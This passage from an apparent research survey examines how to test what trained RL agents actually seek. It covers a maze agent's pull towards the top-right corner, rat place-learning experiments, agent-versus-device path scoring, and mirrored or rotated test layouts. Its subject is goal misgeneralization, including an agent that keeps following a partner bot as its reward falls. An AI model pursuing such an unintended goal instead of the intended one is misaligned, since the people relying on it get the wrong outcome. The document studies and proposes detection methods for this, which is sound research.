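The agent's behavior also fits descriptions other than "two goals". Peli and Alex sketch an agent with one fixed set of values. It gains a little on every turn by being near the top right, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, cares less about later gains, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the level. Such an agent might also turn away from cheese that is a long walk away or far from the corner. They doubt that such a model would predict the agent's choices well, but they had not tested one.

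They favor the view that the agent has several simple tendencies whose influence varies with the situation. One way to compare the two views is to check whether the agent's priorities shift as the mouse moves through a single maze. Data from decision squares alone can't show this, because they contain only one choice per maze. Both sides accept that how strongly the cheese attracts the agent depends on where the cheese is, and this finding matters more than their disagreement for predicting where the agent will go.

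The agent might also seek cheese everywhere but fail to detect it far from the corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or grids of numbers midway through the network, whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. They replaced these values with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's preferred action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same position. So the network detects where the cheese is and uses that information when it chooses a branch. Behaviour alone could not establish this for mazes in which the agent walks away from the cheese. The channels also carry information besides the cheese's position, or the second figure would be close to zero.

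### The corner, or up and to the right?

So far, "seeks the corner" has meant whatever the agent does when it doesn't go for the cheese. The phrase suggests that the agent's goal is a location, but an agent whose goal was to move up and to the right would take the same route and end at the same point, because the mouse always starts at the bottom left and the top right corner is as far in that direction as it can go.

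The training mazes varied in size, which rules out a fixed displacement from the start as the agent's goal. The corner is 2 cells up and 2 cells right of the start in the smallest mazes, and 24 up and 24 right in the largest, so no single displacement would have earned the reward in all of them. The variation in size also rules out a fixed cell of the image as the goal. The generator surrounds small mazes with solid wall to fill the 25 by 25 grid, so the corner of a small maze is far from the corner of the image.

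Mini and colleagues tested the agent in 100 mazes without cheese, where nothing competes with the corner. They scored each square by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the steps along the shortest route there, so that distant squares would not score low merely because the route is long. Squares near the route from the bottom left to the top right scored highest. The agent tends to head that way even without cheese, but this measurement can't show whether it seeks the corner or the direction.

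Mini and colleagues have in effect already tested the agent from different starting squares. The agent has no memory, so placing the mouse on a square and reading off the action probabilities is equivalent to starting a level there. They did this for every open square in a number of mazes and drew the results as arrows. In a typical example, the arrows lead to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from elsewhere. This is evidence against a crude habit of pressing up and right, which would leave the mouse stuck in side branches whose only exit leads down or left. It doesn't show whether the agent seeks the top right corner or the up-and-right direction, because in a square maze a skilled agent with either goal ends in the same cell wherever it starts. Rotating the maze to move the start would have the same limitation.

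Putting a small maze inside a larger image doesn't show whether an agent seeks the maze's top right corner or the image's. The two corners are in different places, but an agent drawn to either one goes to the maze's top right cell, because that is the open cell nearest to the image's corner.

A path that continues beyond the maze's top right corner would show whether an agent seeks that corner or goes as far up and right as it can. The maze could be 15 cells across and sit in the middle of the 25-cell grid, with 5 cells of solid wall on every side. If columns and rows are numbered from the maze's bottom left, its top right cell is (15, 15) and the image's top right corner is (20, 20). A corridor could then run from the maze's right-hand edge at row 5 across to column 20, then up to row 20. An agent that seeks the corner of the maze's original outline would still end at (15, 15). One that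 goes as far up and right as it can would take the corridor to (20, 20), as would one that seeks the open cell nearest to the image's corner. It's hard to see how to distinguish these last two while the image has a fixed frame, because going as far up and right as possible leads to the image's corner.

A dead end halfway along the corridor, at (20, 5), would be a useful addition. An agent that mainly goes right would end there, while one that gives equal weight to up and right would prefer (15, 15). Each layout should be run both without cheese and with cheese next to the start, so that the cheese doesn't steer the choice. As a competence check, the agent should also fetch cheese placed at (20, 20).

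Turner made a comparison close to this test while trying to steer the agent by editing the network's internal activity. He used pairs of mazes that differed only in whether a corridor to the absolute top right was open, and the agent was more strongly attracted to the top right when it was. He credits Grietzer with first noticing that the attraction grows as the farthest reachable square gets closer to the image's corner. Seeking the original maze's corner would not explain this, so the observation favours a direction goal or a pull towards the corner of the image. But Turner gives examples rather than counts, and he does not report how often the mouse reaches the old corner and continues past it.

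One statistical result gives only weak evidence that the agent seeks the maze's own top right corner rather than the image's. Peli and Alex used the cheese's position in the image, measured as its distance from the bottom left of the grid, to predict whether the agent would go for the cheese. These predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing "cheese". Predictions from the cheese's distance to the maze's top right square were right 77.3 per cent of the time. However, distance from the bottom left is a poor measure of closeness to the top right. If the bottom left is (0, 0), cheese at (24, 0), in the bottom right corner of the grid, is 24 away, and cheese at (17, 17) is also about 24 away, though it is much closer to the top right. Distance from the image's top right corner would be a fairer comparison. The result also doesn't show where the agent goes when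 it doesn't go for the cheese.

Sometimes the agent doesn't reach the corner. Turner shows a maze in which it heads up and right but settles in a dead end well below the top right, even though the top right square is always open in these mazes. This seems odd for an agent that seeks the corner and can find its way there. An agent with a rough tendency to move up and right could easily get stuck in such a dead end. So could one that seeks the corner but relied on the cheese during training to mark the last part of the route. Putting cheese in the corner of the same maze would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that then reaches the corner is able to navigate there and lacked only the cheese as a marker.

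Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the behaviour they saw, but they opened the end wall only in CoinRun. No test reported by them, Mini and colleagues, Peli and Alex, or Turner counts how often the agent goes past a maze's corner when it can. Such a test would need no new training, since the trained networks and an editor for drawing mazes by hand already exist. For now, "heads up and to the right unless cheese is close" is a safer description of the agent's behaviour than "seeks the corner".

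## Changing the start: rats in mazes and agents in grids

In CoinRun the character always starts at the far left, and in the maze game the mouse always starts at the bottom left. If neither the start nor the layout changes, an agent can earn every reward by repeating a fixed series of movements, with no information about where the reward is. Psychologists faced this problem with rats in the 1940s and dealt with it by starting the rat from a different place.

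### Starting from the opposite arm

The classic apparatus is a maze shaped like a plus sign. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes a version in which the rat starts in the south arm on every trial and finds food in the west arm. The rat could learn to turn left at the centre, as stimulus-response theories of learning proposed, or it could learn where the food is and go there, as cognitive theories proposed.

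To separate the two, the experimenter starts the rat in the north arm. The rat now reaches the centre facing south, so its usual left turn takes it into the east arm. A rat that has learned the place must turn right, which it never had to do in training, to enter the west arm.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish compared learning a place with learning a turn in *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946). Hamilton, Akers and colleagues describe the design in *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*. The maze had two start arms. For some rats, the food stayed in one place, so the correct turn depended on the start. For others, the same turn was always correct, so the food's place depended on the start. The rats with a fixed place learned quickly, and those with a fixed turn learned much more slowly.

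This shows which rule rats learn more easily when only one works. But when an agent's reward never moves, both rules work and nothing in training favours either. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, put rats in this situation by training them to go from one start box to one baited arm, four times a day for 14 days. On days 8 and 16, after 28 and 56 training trials, each rat had one test from the opposite start box. On day 8 the untreated rats went to the place where the food had been, but by day 16 they made their old turn and entered the wrong arm.

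"Untreated" means that the rats got an injection of salt water before the test. Other rats got lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to silence either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference on day 8 and made the old turn on day 16. Rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place on both days. Rats could therefore still find the place on day 16, although untreated rats normally made the old turn.

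The result of a test like this holds only for the amount of training that came before it. Testing an artificial agent only at the end of training would miss any earlier change in what it seeks, but it is easy enough to save copies during training and test those too.

### A place or a direction?

Packard and McGaugh called the rats that entered the west arm place learners. But those rats may have learned only to head west, since the food lay west of the centre whichever arm they started from.

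Moving the whole maze distinguishes between these explanations. Suppose the experimenter slides it west until the end of the east arm is where the end of the west arm was. A rat that seeks the old place in the room must now enter the east arm.

| What the rat learned | Training: south start | North start | Maze moved, south start | Maze moved, north start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to that place in the room | west | west | east | east |
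| Head west | west | west | west | west |
| Turn left | west | east | west | east |

The rat has only two arms to choose from, so no single trial can distinguish all three rules. The two trials in the moved maze together distinguish them, as long as the rat follows the same rule in both.

Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews published an experiment of this kind in 1949. They moved and rotated a T-shaped maze between trials so that only one rule reliably led each group of rats to food, according to *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* (Hamilton, Akers and colleagues, 2008). Three groups could rely on a turn, two on a direction and one on a place. The place group made more errors than the turn and direction groups. Blodgett and his colleagues concluded that place contributed almost nothing, and that the rats in the 1946 experiment might have been following a direction.

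Skinner and colleagues repeated the finding in 2003, in a T-maze and in an open field. They thought Packard and McGaugh's rats had probably preferred a direction on day 8, not a place. The opposite-arm test can't distinguish the two, because both rules send the rat west. It still shows that the rats switched from another rule to repeating the same turn.

### Moving the pool

Blodgett's experiment, like Tolman's, compared how easily rats learn different rules. In 2007, Hamilton and other colleagues ran a moved-pool experiment that shows what rats learn when several rules work. It used the Morris water task, a version of the water maze in which the platform is hidden just below the surface of a round pool of cloudy water. The rat starts from several points around the edge, so no fixed series of turns will lead it to the platform, but it can see posters and other features of the room.

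The pool was 1.5 metres across and stood on rollers. After training, the experimenters removed the platform, rolled the pool 75 centimetres across the room and let the rat swim for 30 seconds. The platform's old place in the room was then on one side of the pool, and its usual place within the pool was on the opposite side. The rats preferred the usual place within the pool after both 8 and 36 training trials. They treated the old place in the room like a spot that had never held a platform.

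Hamilton and colleagues then looked for training that would make rats prefer the place in the room. They ran six experiments, each with a new set of rats.

| Training before the test in a moved pool | Went first to the platform's old place in the room |
|---|---|
| Up to 240 swims, pool and platform fixed | 0 of 8 |
| Two-minute stays on the platform, with no swimming in that room | at most 4 of 16 |
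| Platform moved after every fourth swim | 2 of 8 |
| Pool alternating between two positions, platform fixed in the room | 2 of 8 |
| Pool moving among four positions, platform fixed in the room | 6 of 8 |
| Pool almost full of water, pool and platform fixed | 6 of 8 |

The first row gives the strongest evidence. The experimenters tested those eight rats after 60, 120, 180 and 240 swims, and every time all eight went first to the usual place within the pool. As a competence check, another eight rats had the same training but took their tests in an unmoved pool, and all of them swam to the right spot. The rows with six rats out of eight are weaker on their own, because if each rat chose between two places at random, at least six of the eight would choose a given place about 14 per cent of the time.

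In the fourth row's experiment, the platform stayed in one place in the room while the pool moved between two positions. By the end of training, the rats swam to the platform with the pool in either position. When the pool was moved to a third position, six of the eight rats first went to one of the spots where the platform had been, relative to the pool, during training. They seem to have learned a separate response for each pool position instead of a single place in the room. This matters for training agents because success from every training position can look like place learning.

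After training with four pool positions, most rats found the platform's place when the pool stood somewhere new. They learned more slowly than rats for which the platform kept its place within the pool, which agrees with Blodgett's result. This doesn't quite prove place learning, because the new pool positions lay between the old ones, and a rat that blended the responses it had learned for the two nearest positions would also have headed for the right place. A pool position well outside the training range would be a harder test.

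### What "direction" means in a round pool

Hamilton and colleagues call the rats' usual behaviour "directional responding", but it isn't a direction goal like that of an agent that goes as far right as it can. Suppose the centre of the training pool is at (0, 0) and the platform is halfway to the eastern wall, at (37.5, 0), with distances in centimetres. From a start at the north-west edge, the platform lies roughly east-south-east. From the north-east edge, at about (53, 53), it lies almost due south and slightly to the west. No single compass heading leads to the platform from both starts, and a rat that kept going east would have ended at the wall.

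The test swims began at the north or south edge of the pool, where no training swim had begun, and the rats still found the usual place within the pool. If they had learned a separate heading for each training start, they may have blended those headings to get there. The simpler explanation is that they were seeking a location measured within the pool, which is the alternative reading in *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*. Hamilton and colleagues also moved towards this explanation because of the 2008 results.

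The rats that had only sat on the platform had never swum in that room, so they can't have learned to swim in a particular direction there. Even so, 12 of the 16 went first to the platform's usual place within the moved pool. The preference was modest, and none of the four measures of where these rats swam and searched differed significantly between the two places.

The other experiment used the almost full pool, which left 4 centimetres of wall showing instead of 22. Most of the rats headed for the old place in the room. If rats set their course by the room and used the wall only to judge where to stop, hiding most of the wall should not have changed their course. The result suggests that they normally use the wall to work out where the platform is, and not just how far to swim. Testing rats in a wider pool would help show whether they search at a fixed distance from the wall or at the same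 fraction of the way across.

The preference for the room faded with more training. In the follow-up, Hamilton and colleagues trained three groups of eight new rats in the almost full pool, for 12, 24 or 36 swims, and then moved the pool. Seven rats in the 12-swim group headed for the old place in the room, compared with four in the 24-swim group and none in the 36-swim group. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the rats gradually came to rely on what they could still see of the pool and its transparent barrier.

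The training results did not show this change. By the last few swims, all three groups found the platform in about four to six seconds, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. The preference after 12 swims was weak, and as a group those rats showed no significant difference between the two places on any single measure. The trend across the three groups is better evidence, because the effect of training was significant on three of the four measures.

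In *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton found that 24-day-old rats follow the same pattern as adults in an ordinary pool. Akers and others later found that rats begin to navigate by direction at about 20 days old and by place at about 26. A 24-day-old rat that ignores the old place in the room may therefore be unable to use it, rather than preferring something else.

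### Repeating moves without a body

In some simulations, an agent's actions are relative to its body, such as "go forward" and "turn left". In others, actions such as "up" and "left" move the agent in a fixed direction on the screen, whichever way it came from, so it has no left-turn action to repeat.

This affects what the opposite-arm test can show. Suppose an agent in the plus-shaped maze has learned to repeat a fixed sequence that takes it from the south arm to the west arm. If its actions are relative to its body, the sequence is "forward to the centre, turn left, forward". Starting from the north arm, it walks into the east arm, as the rats did on day 16. If its actions are fixed to the image, the sequence is "up to the centre, then left". Starting from the north arm, it pushes against the end of the arm and then against the side wall. Only the first agent looks competent, although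 both have learned equally little about where the food is.

An agent without memory, like the ones in CoinRun and the maze game, can't follow a sequence of moves, but it can still memorise a route by learning what to do on the squares along it and no others. It does well as long as it stays on that route.

### Moving the goal and moving the start in a grid

Langosco and colleagues described this kind of failure in a grid world, separate from their experiments with video games. The grid is 20 squares by 20, and at each step a policy moves up, down, left or right. They imagined a policy trained with one fixed start and one fixed goal square. When these change, the policy might keep going to the old goal square, get lost away from its usual route, or reach the goal wherever it is.

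No agent learned anything in this experiment. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths by rule, each from a random square:

- **In-distribution:** the goal is in its usual square, and the path is the shortest way there.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the goal has moved, but the path is the shortest way to the old square.
- **Capability failure:** the goal is in its usual square, and the path is 50 random steps, unless it meets the old route from start to goal. From there it follows the route.
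- **Robust:** the goal has moved, and the path is the shortest way to it.

Moving only the goal would not distinguish a memorised route from a location goal, because a policy that has only memorised the route would still walk from the same start to the old square, as would a policy that seeks that square. Moving only the start exposes the memorised route but, as in layout B of the corridor, does not distinguish a location goal from an object goal. Separating all three requires moving both the start and the goal.

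### Scoring a path as an agent's or a device's

A person can easily tell random wandering from a direct walk to the wrong square. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't depend on human judgment, so they used one from Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a path.

According to the agent explanation, the path comes from something trying to reach a particular square. The calculation gives equal weight to every possible goal, which includes every accessible square and the goal's actual square. According to the device explanation, the path comes from a simple rule that looks only at the next cell in the direction of the last move. That cell can be empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and the rule assigns one of four moves to each type. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible rules, which also have equal weight.

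Both explanations allow for mistakes. With probability ε, a candidate makes a random move instead of the one its goal or rule calls for, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The result is two likelihoods, p(agent) and p(device), which give the probability of the observed path under each explanation. If the explanations start with equal weight, the probability that the path came from an agent is

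p(agent) / (p(agent) + p(device)).

Langosco and colleagues report the likelihoods as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Type of path | −log p(agent) | −log p(device) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

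In the second row the logarithms differ by 15.9, so the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation. Langosco and colleagues' two conditions for goal misgeneralization are low reward and behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal. The paths to the old square therefore meet both conditions, while the wandering paths meet only the first.

A robust policy and one with the wrong goal both score 0.9999 in the last column, so the reward is needed to tell them apart. The same calculation can also estimate which square a policy is heading for, by comparing how well each possible goal explains the path.

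The score of 0.0674 is weaker evidence about memorised routes than it might seem. Fifty moves, each chosen at random from four options, have a negative log probability of 50 × log 4, or about 69.3, which is almost exactly the device figure in that row. The simple rules therefore explain these paths no better than chance. The policy doesn't count as an agent because Langosco and colleagues had it move at random when off its route. A real network might behave in a more orderly way, such as by repeatedly pressing "up", and the scores could then be quite different.

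The result also depends on which goals and rules are included. All the possible goals are squares, so none is a direction. For example, a policy might move right for ten steps along an open row. A quarter of the 256 rules respond to an empty cell by moving right, and each of these produces the ten moves with a probability of about 0.12, averaged over ε. The device explanation therefore gives the path a probability of at least 0.03. The agent explanation divides its weight among about 400 squares, of which at most ten lie straight ahead and far enough away, so it gives the path a probability of only about 0.003. The calculation favours "device" by about ten to one, even though an agent with a direction goal would behave in the same way. Adding "as far right as possible" to the list of goals would change the result.

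Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to decide which goals to list and how much weight to give each, and that the computation soon becomes unmanageable in large or complex environments. They used the method to check their definition in a world of 400 squares, and did not apply it to the CoinRun or maze agents.

### Using random starts

Experimenters can randomise the start in training, in testing or in both. In training, random starts make a single memorised route useless and, like the varying sizes of the mouse's mazes, rule out a displacement goal. The several starting points in the water task had this effect before the experimenters moved the pool. In testing, random starts show whether an agent that always began in the same place during training has learned anything beyond its route.

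An agent trained from only a few starts might memorise a route from each, much like the rats that learned one answer for each of two pool positions. It would then pass any test that reused those starts. The test should therefore include starts that training never used, some of them outside the area the training starts covered, so that the agent can't succeed by blending routes it knows.

The most informative version moves the start and the reward independently and records where the agent stops. The corridor agent, for example, learned to run from cell 2 to a coin at cell 10. Experimenters can test it in a much longer corridor, starting it at cells 2, 5 and 9 and moving the coin to a new cell each time. If it stops at cell 10 on every run, a location goal fits. If it stops at 10, 13 and 17, a displacement of eight cells fits. If it stops wherever the coin is, an object goal fits. With many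 runs, experimenters can measure how much the stopping point varies relative to the level, the start and the coin. It should vary least relative to whichever of these the agent is using.

If the agent goes to many different places from new starts, experimenters can check its competence by leaving the reward in its usual place and changing only the start. Only the starts from which the agent still reaches the reward are worth using in tests that move the reward. An agent that gets lost from new starts even with the reward in its usual place may have learned only a route.

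## Mirrored and rotated layouts

Mirroring or rotating a whole level changes the direction of the shortest route to the coin, but not its length or the obstacles along it. Moving only the coin or only the start changes all three, so a lower score may just mean that the new level is harder.

### Three ways to mirror a level

Researchers can mirror the level itself, the image the agent receives, or the image and the controls together:

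- If they mirror the level, the game builds the layout the other way round and the agent plays it as usual. Pressing "right" still moves the character right on the screen.
- If they flip only the image, the level stays as it was, but the agent receives a mirrored picture of it. Pressing "right" now moves the character left in that picture.
- If they flip the image and the controls, the agent receives a mirrored picture, and the software swaps "left" and "right" before passing each action to the game. Pressing "right" moves the character right in the picture again.

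In the training corridor, the agent starts at cell 2 and the coin is at cell 10. Suppose one agent always presses the button that moves it towards the coin it sees in the picture, and another always presses "right".

| Manipulation | Coin appears | Agent that presses towards the coin | Agent that always presses "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | on the right | reaches it | reaches it |
| Level mirrored | on the left | reaches it | misses it |
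| Image flipped | on the left | misses it | reaches it |
| Image and controls flipped | on the left | reaches it | misses it |

Flipping only the image tests whether the agent can cope with reversed controls, and it gives the wrong answer about what the agent seeks. The agent that ignores the coin collects the reward, while the agent that seeks it runs to the opposite end. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in training, where flipping the observation reverses the rewards for the left and right actions.

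The upside-down view that left Shah and colleagues' agent stuck also changed only the observation, and they class the result as a failure of capability. Another test of the same agent is more informative about its goal. In training, a partner bot had often visited the coloured spheres in the correct order, and the agent had learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed it through the obstacles while the agent's reward fell further and further below zero. The agent could still navigate, so this failure is evidence that it sought to follow its partner.

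Flipping the image and the controls together should give the same result as mirroring the level, provided the game works the same way in both directions. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses this method to simulate a robot in a mirror-image house. It flips the camera image, swaps "turn left" with "turn right" and leaves "move forward" unchanged. It does this to produce extra training examples, but the method would also suit a goal test in a game whose levels researchers can't edit. Unlike mirroring the level, flipping the image also reverses how each object is drawn, which doesn't matter for a round coin but could matter for a character that always faced right in training.

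### The equivariance condition

The prediction for a mirrored level can be stated exactly. Let π(a | s) be the probability that a policy π chooses action a in situation s. Let g be a transformation, such as a left-right mirror, with gs the transformed situation and ga the transformed action. For the mirror, g turns "right" into "left". A policy whose only goal is to reach the coin should satisfy

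π(ga | gs) = π(a | s).

An equivariant agent is as likely to go left in the mirrored level as it was to go right in the original. At the start of the training corridor, s, a coin-seeker and an agent with the goal of going right both have π(right | s) = 1. In the mirror image, gs, the coin-seeker has π(left | gs) = 1, as equivariance requires. The other agent still goes right, so it has π(left | gs) = 0 and is not equivariant.

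van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, set out what has to be true of the environment for it to have such a symmetry. The transformation must preserve both the rewards and the way actions change the situation:

R(s, a) = R(gs, ga)

T(s′ | s, a) = T(gs′ | gs, ga)

Here R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. A standard example is a cart that has to balance a pole. If the pole falls to the left, the cart needs the mirror image of the response that works when the pole falls to the right.

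The condition on T rules out many transformations. Turning CoinRun upside down violates the condition because the character still falls downwards. Chess pawns cause a similar problem because they move in only one direction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) therefore uses 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling to test the chess engine Leela Chess Zero under rotations and reflections of the board. Rotating or reflecting one of these positions doesn't change the game, so the engine should give it the same evaluation.

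If R stands for what the agent seeks rather than the reward it was trained on, the condition on R helps predict which goals will fail the test. Mirroring the layout doesn't change the value of touching the coin, but it does change the value of a move to the right, which becomes a move to the left. *rQdia* (2025) makes the same point about rotating the image when the reward is for moving right.

An agent that seeks the coin can still violate the equation. If two routes to the coin are equally short, it may always take the upper one, both in the original grid and in its upside-down copy. Van der Pol and colleagues show that at least one of the best policies in a symmetric environment satisfies the equation, but others may not. Testers can avoid mistaking this habit for a different goal by comparing where the agent ends up, or by accepting any step along a shortest route.

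Lack of practice is a more serious problem. An ordinary network has to learn leftward and rightward movement separately, so a mirrored level may be much harder for an agent that has only practised going right, even though it is no harder for an ideal player. The test therefore still needs a competence check. Van der Pol and colleagues built networks that satisfy the equation by design, and these learned faster than ordinary networks in the pole-balancing task, a grid world and the video game Pong.

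### The corridor in a mirror

Mirroring the training corridor replaces each cell number x with 10 − x. The start moves from cell 2 to cell 8 and the coin from cell 10 to cell 0. The end wall stands just left of cell 0, and whatever closed the corridor's left end in training now closes its right end. As in layout C, the two ends must look different.

The last column of the table shows the same mirrored corridor with its right-hand end moved out to cell 20.

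| Goal | Training | Mirrored | Mirrored and extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Landmark | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Location | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Direction | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Displacement | 10 | 10 | 16 |

In the mirrored corridor, an agent with an object or landmark goal ends at cell 0, because the coin and the wall have moved together. An agent with one of the other three goals ends at cell 10. An agent with the displacement goal would go to cell 16, eight cells to the right of the start, but the corridor ends at cell 10. Mirroring therefore distinguishes the two groups of goals but not the goals within each group.

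Extending the corridor separates the location, direction and displacement goals. Separating the object goal from the landmark goal requires a level where the coin is away from the wall, such as layout A, where only the coin moved. Together, the extended mirror and layout A separate all five goals, as long as the agent seeks the same thing in both.

These predictions assume that "right" means right in the level. Suppose the agent's actions are "forward" and "turn", and that mirroring the level also turns the agent to face left. An agent that goes forward as far as it can would then end at the coin, and so would one that goes eight cells forward. A goal passes the test if its reference frame turns with the level. Experimenters can expose a goal that depends on the agent's body by mirroring the level but leaving the agent facing the way it did in training. The coin-seeker then has to turn around,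 while the agent that goes forward ends at cell 10.

### Blind transformations

Some transformations move most of a level but leave the agent's target where it was. A test that uses such a transformation cannot detect that the agent is pursuing that target, because the agent still passes.

In the mouse mazes, the mouse starts in the bottom left corner and the cheese is usually in the top right. Reflecting a maze about the diagonal between these corners rearranges the walls and swaps "up" with "right", but leaves both corners in place. An agent that seeks the top right corner still reaches the cheese. So does an agent that goes as far up and to the right as it can, because the swap doesn't change that combined direction. The reflection could expose an agent that prefers going up to going right, but not either of these two.

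A square maze has eight symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. They put the start and the cheese in only four different arrangements.

| Transformation | Start | Cheese | Agent that seeks the top right corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, or reflection about the diagonal through the top right | bottom left | top right | reaches the cheese |
| Left-right mirror, or quarter turn anticlockwise | bottom right | top left | goes to the empty top right corner |
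| Top-bottom mirror, or quarter turn clockwise | top left | bottom right | goes to the empty top right corner |
| Half turn, or reflection about the other diagonal | top right | bottom left | is already there |

A half turn is a poor choice because it starts a corner-seeking agent in its corner, where it may stay, and a lost agent may stay there too. A left-right mirror is better because a corner-seeker has to travel to an empty corner, which shows that it can still navigate. None of the eight rotations and reflections can distinguish the goal of reaching the corner from the goal of moving up and right, and neither can moving the start.

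Simulated robots have blind transformations too. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023) lists several reflections of walking robots. Swapping the left and right legs of a two-legged walker leaves its reward unchanged. Swapping the front and back legs of a four-legged robot called Ant changes its forward velocity from v to −v, which reverses the sign of its reward for forward progress. A front-back reflection can therefore help test whether a robot simply goes forward, but a left-right reflection cannot.

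A test can also fail to show what an agent seeks because the agent's input doesn't change. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) describes agents that receive every image turned so that their character faces up. The software turns the chosen action back before the game carries it out. If experimenters rotate a level by 90 degrees together with the character, this agent receives the same picture, apart from any effects at the image's edges, so it will make the same choices whatever it seeks. A mirrored level would still look different to it, because a reflection swaps the character's left and right.

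### Reflected bricks in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows, and a popular claim is that trained agents learn to aim for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this claim using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In one frame, the tunnel was highly salient. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel somewhere else should be salient too.

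They used an editable version of the game to reflect the bricks from left to right, first alone and then with the ball and paddle. The tunnel did not keep its pattern of saliency in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. They concluded that its saliency depended heavily on location.

Reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle together is a fairer test than reflecting only the bricks. Reflecting only the bricks changes where the tunnel is relative to the ball, so even an agent that aims at tunnels would have to respond differently. Neither reflection shows where the agent sends the ball, because the experiment measured saliency and not behaviour, and the two can diverge. In another experiment, Atrey and colleagues altered the score shown on the screen in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The agent's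 reward fell by different amounts depending on how they altered the score, but the saliency maps hardly changed.

The Breakout result is therefore good evidence that a saliency map is not enough to conclude that an agent aims at tunnels, though it provides only weak evidence about what the agent seeks. A behavioural test would mirror the whole game, including the ball's direction of travel, and count how often the ball enters the tunnel on each side. It would also need to check that the agent keeps the ball in play equally well in the original and mirrored games.

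In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) compared agents' scores on original and altered Atari games. They concentrated on changes that people handle without losing performance, so that a lower score would not simply reflect a harder game. One change shifts the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice. They recruited 128 people to play 15 games and one variation of each. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested scored lower on the variations than on the originals.

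The same comparison could show whether a mirrored game is fair to a human player. It wouldn't show that the agent had kept its skill, because people can already move in both directions before they play. A lower score alone also doesn't show what an agent was seeking when it lost points.

### A language model on transformed grids

Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated the text grids in which GPT-OSS-20B steered towards a stated goal square. They generated ten random grids for each combination of five grid sizes, from 7 to 15 cells across, and six obstacle densities, then paired each of the 300 grids with a transformed copy. The model made ten attempts per grid, and each attempt stopped after 1.5 times the number of moves in the shortest route.

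Arghal and colleagues made copies of the grid by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (exchanging rows with columns), or swapping the start and the goal. Transposing keeps the top left and bottom right corners in place, so if the goal is in one of them, the test can't distinguish an agent that seeks the goal from one that seeks that corner. Swapping the start and the goal keeps the map the same and reverses the journey, so the shortest route is equally long.

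A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared each grid with its transformed copy. This test ranks the differences within pairs by size, then checks whether increases and decreases balance out. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if the transformation made no systematic difference. An effect size of 0 means perfect balance, and 0.1 is usually considered small.

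| Transformation | Reaching the goal: p-value | Effect size | Share of moves that were optimal: p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.582 | 0.059 | 0.784 | 0.022 |
| Rotation | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.838 | 0.016 |
| Start and goal swapped | 0.391 | 0.085 | 0.179 | 0.109 |
| Transposition | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.042 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the small effect sizes suggest that any average difference was small, though not necessarily zero. The model evidently stayed competent when the grids changed orientation, unlike Shah and colleagues' agent when its view was upside down.

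Arghal and colleagues go further and conclude that information relevant to the task drives the model's behaviour, not incidental features of particular grids. The test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the original grids were random. Suppose the model is biased towards going up, and reaches the goal in 90 per cent of attempts when the goal is above the start but only 70 per cent when it is below. If half the grids have the goal above, the average is 80 per cent. Turning every grid upside down swaps the two halves, so the average stays the same. Success falls by 20 points in half the pairs and rises by 20 points in the other half, so the signed-rank test would show no significant difference.

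This cancellation happens whenever the generator is as likely to produce a grid as its mirror image. A strong preference for one direction could then go undetected, however many grids the experimenters used. A null result would be better evidence if the original grids mostly had the goal on one side, because a preference for that side would show up as a drop in the copies. With random grids, experimenters can group the pairs by where the goal lay in the original and test each group separately, which would reveal the 20-point drop in the example.

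The prompt also limits what the result can show, because it marks the goal square with a letter and instructs the model to reach it in as few steps as possible. The experiment didn't train the model with the goal always in one corner, so the model had no particular reason to adopt that corner as a goal. The experiment tested whether the model pursues a stated goal equally well in every orientation. Even equal performance doesn't mean the model ignores everything else, since in other grids it was drawn to a key it didn't need.

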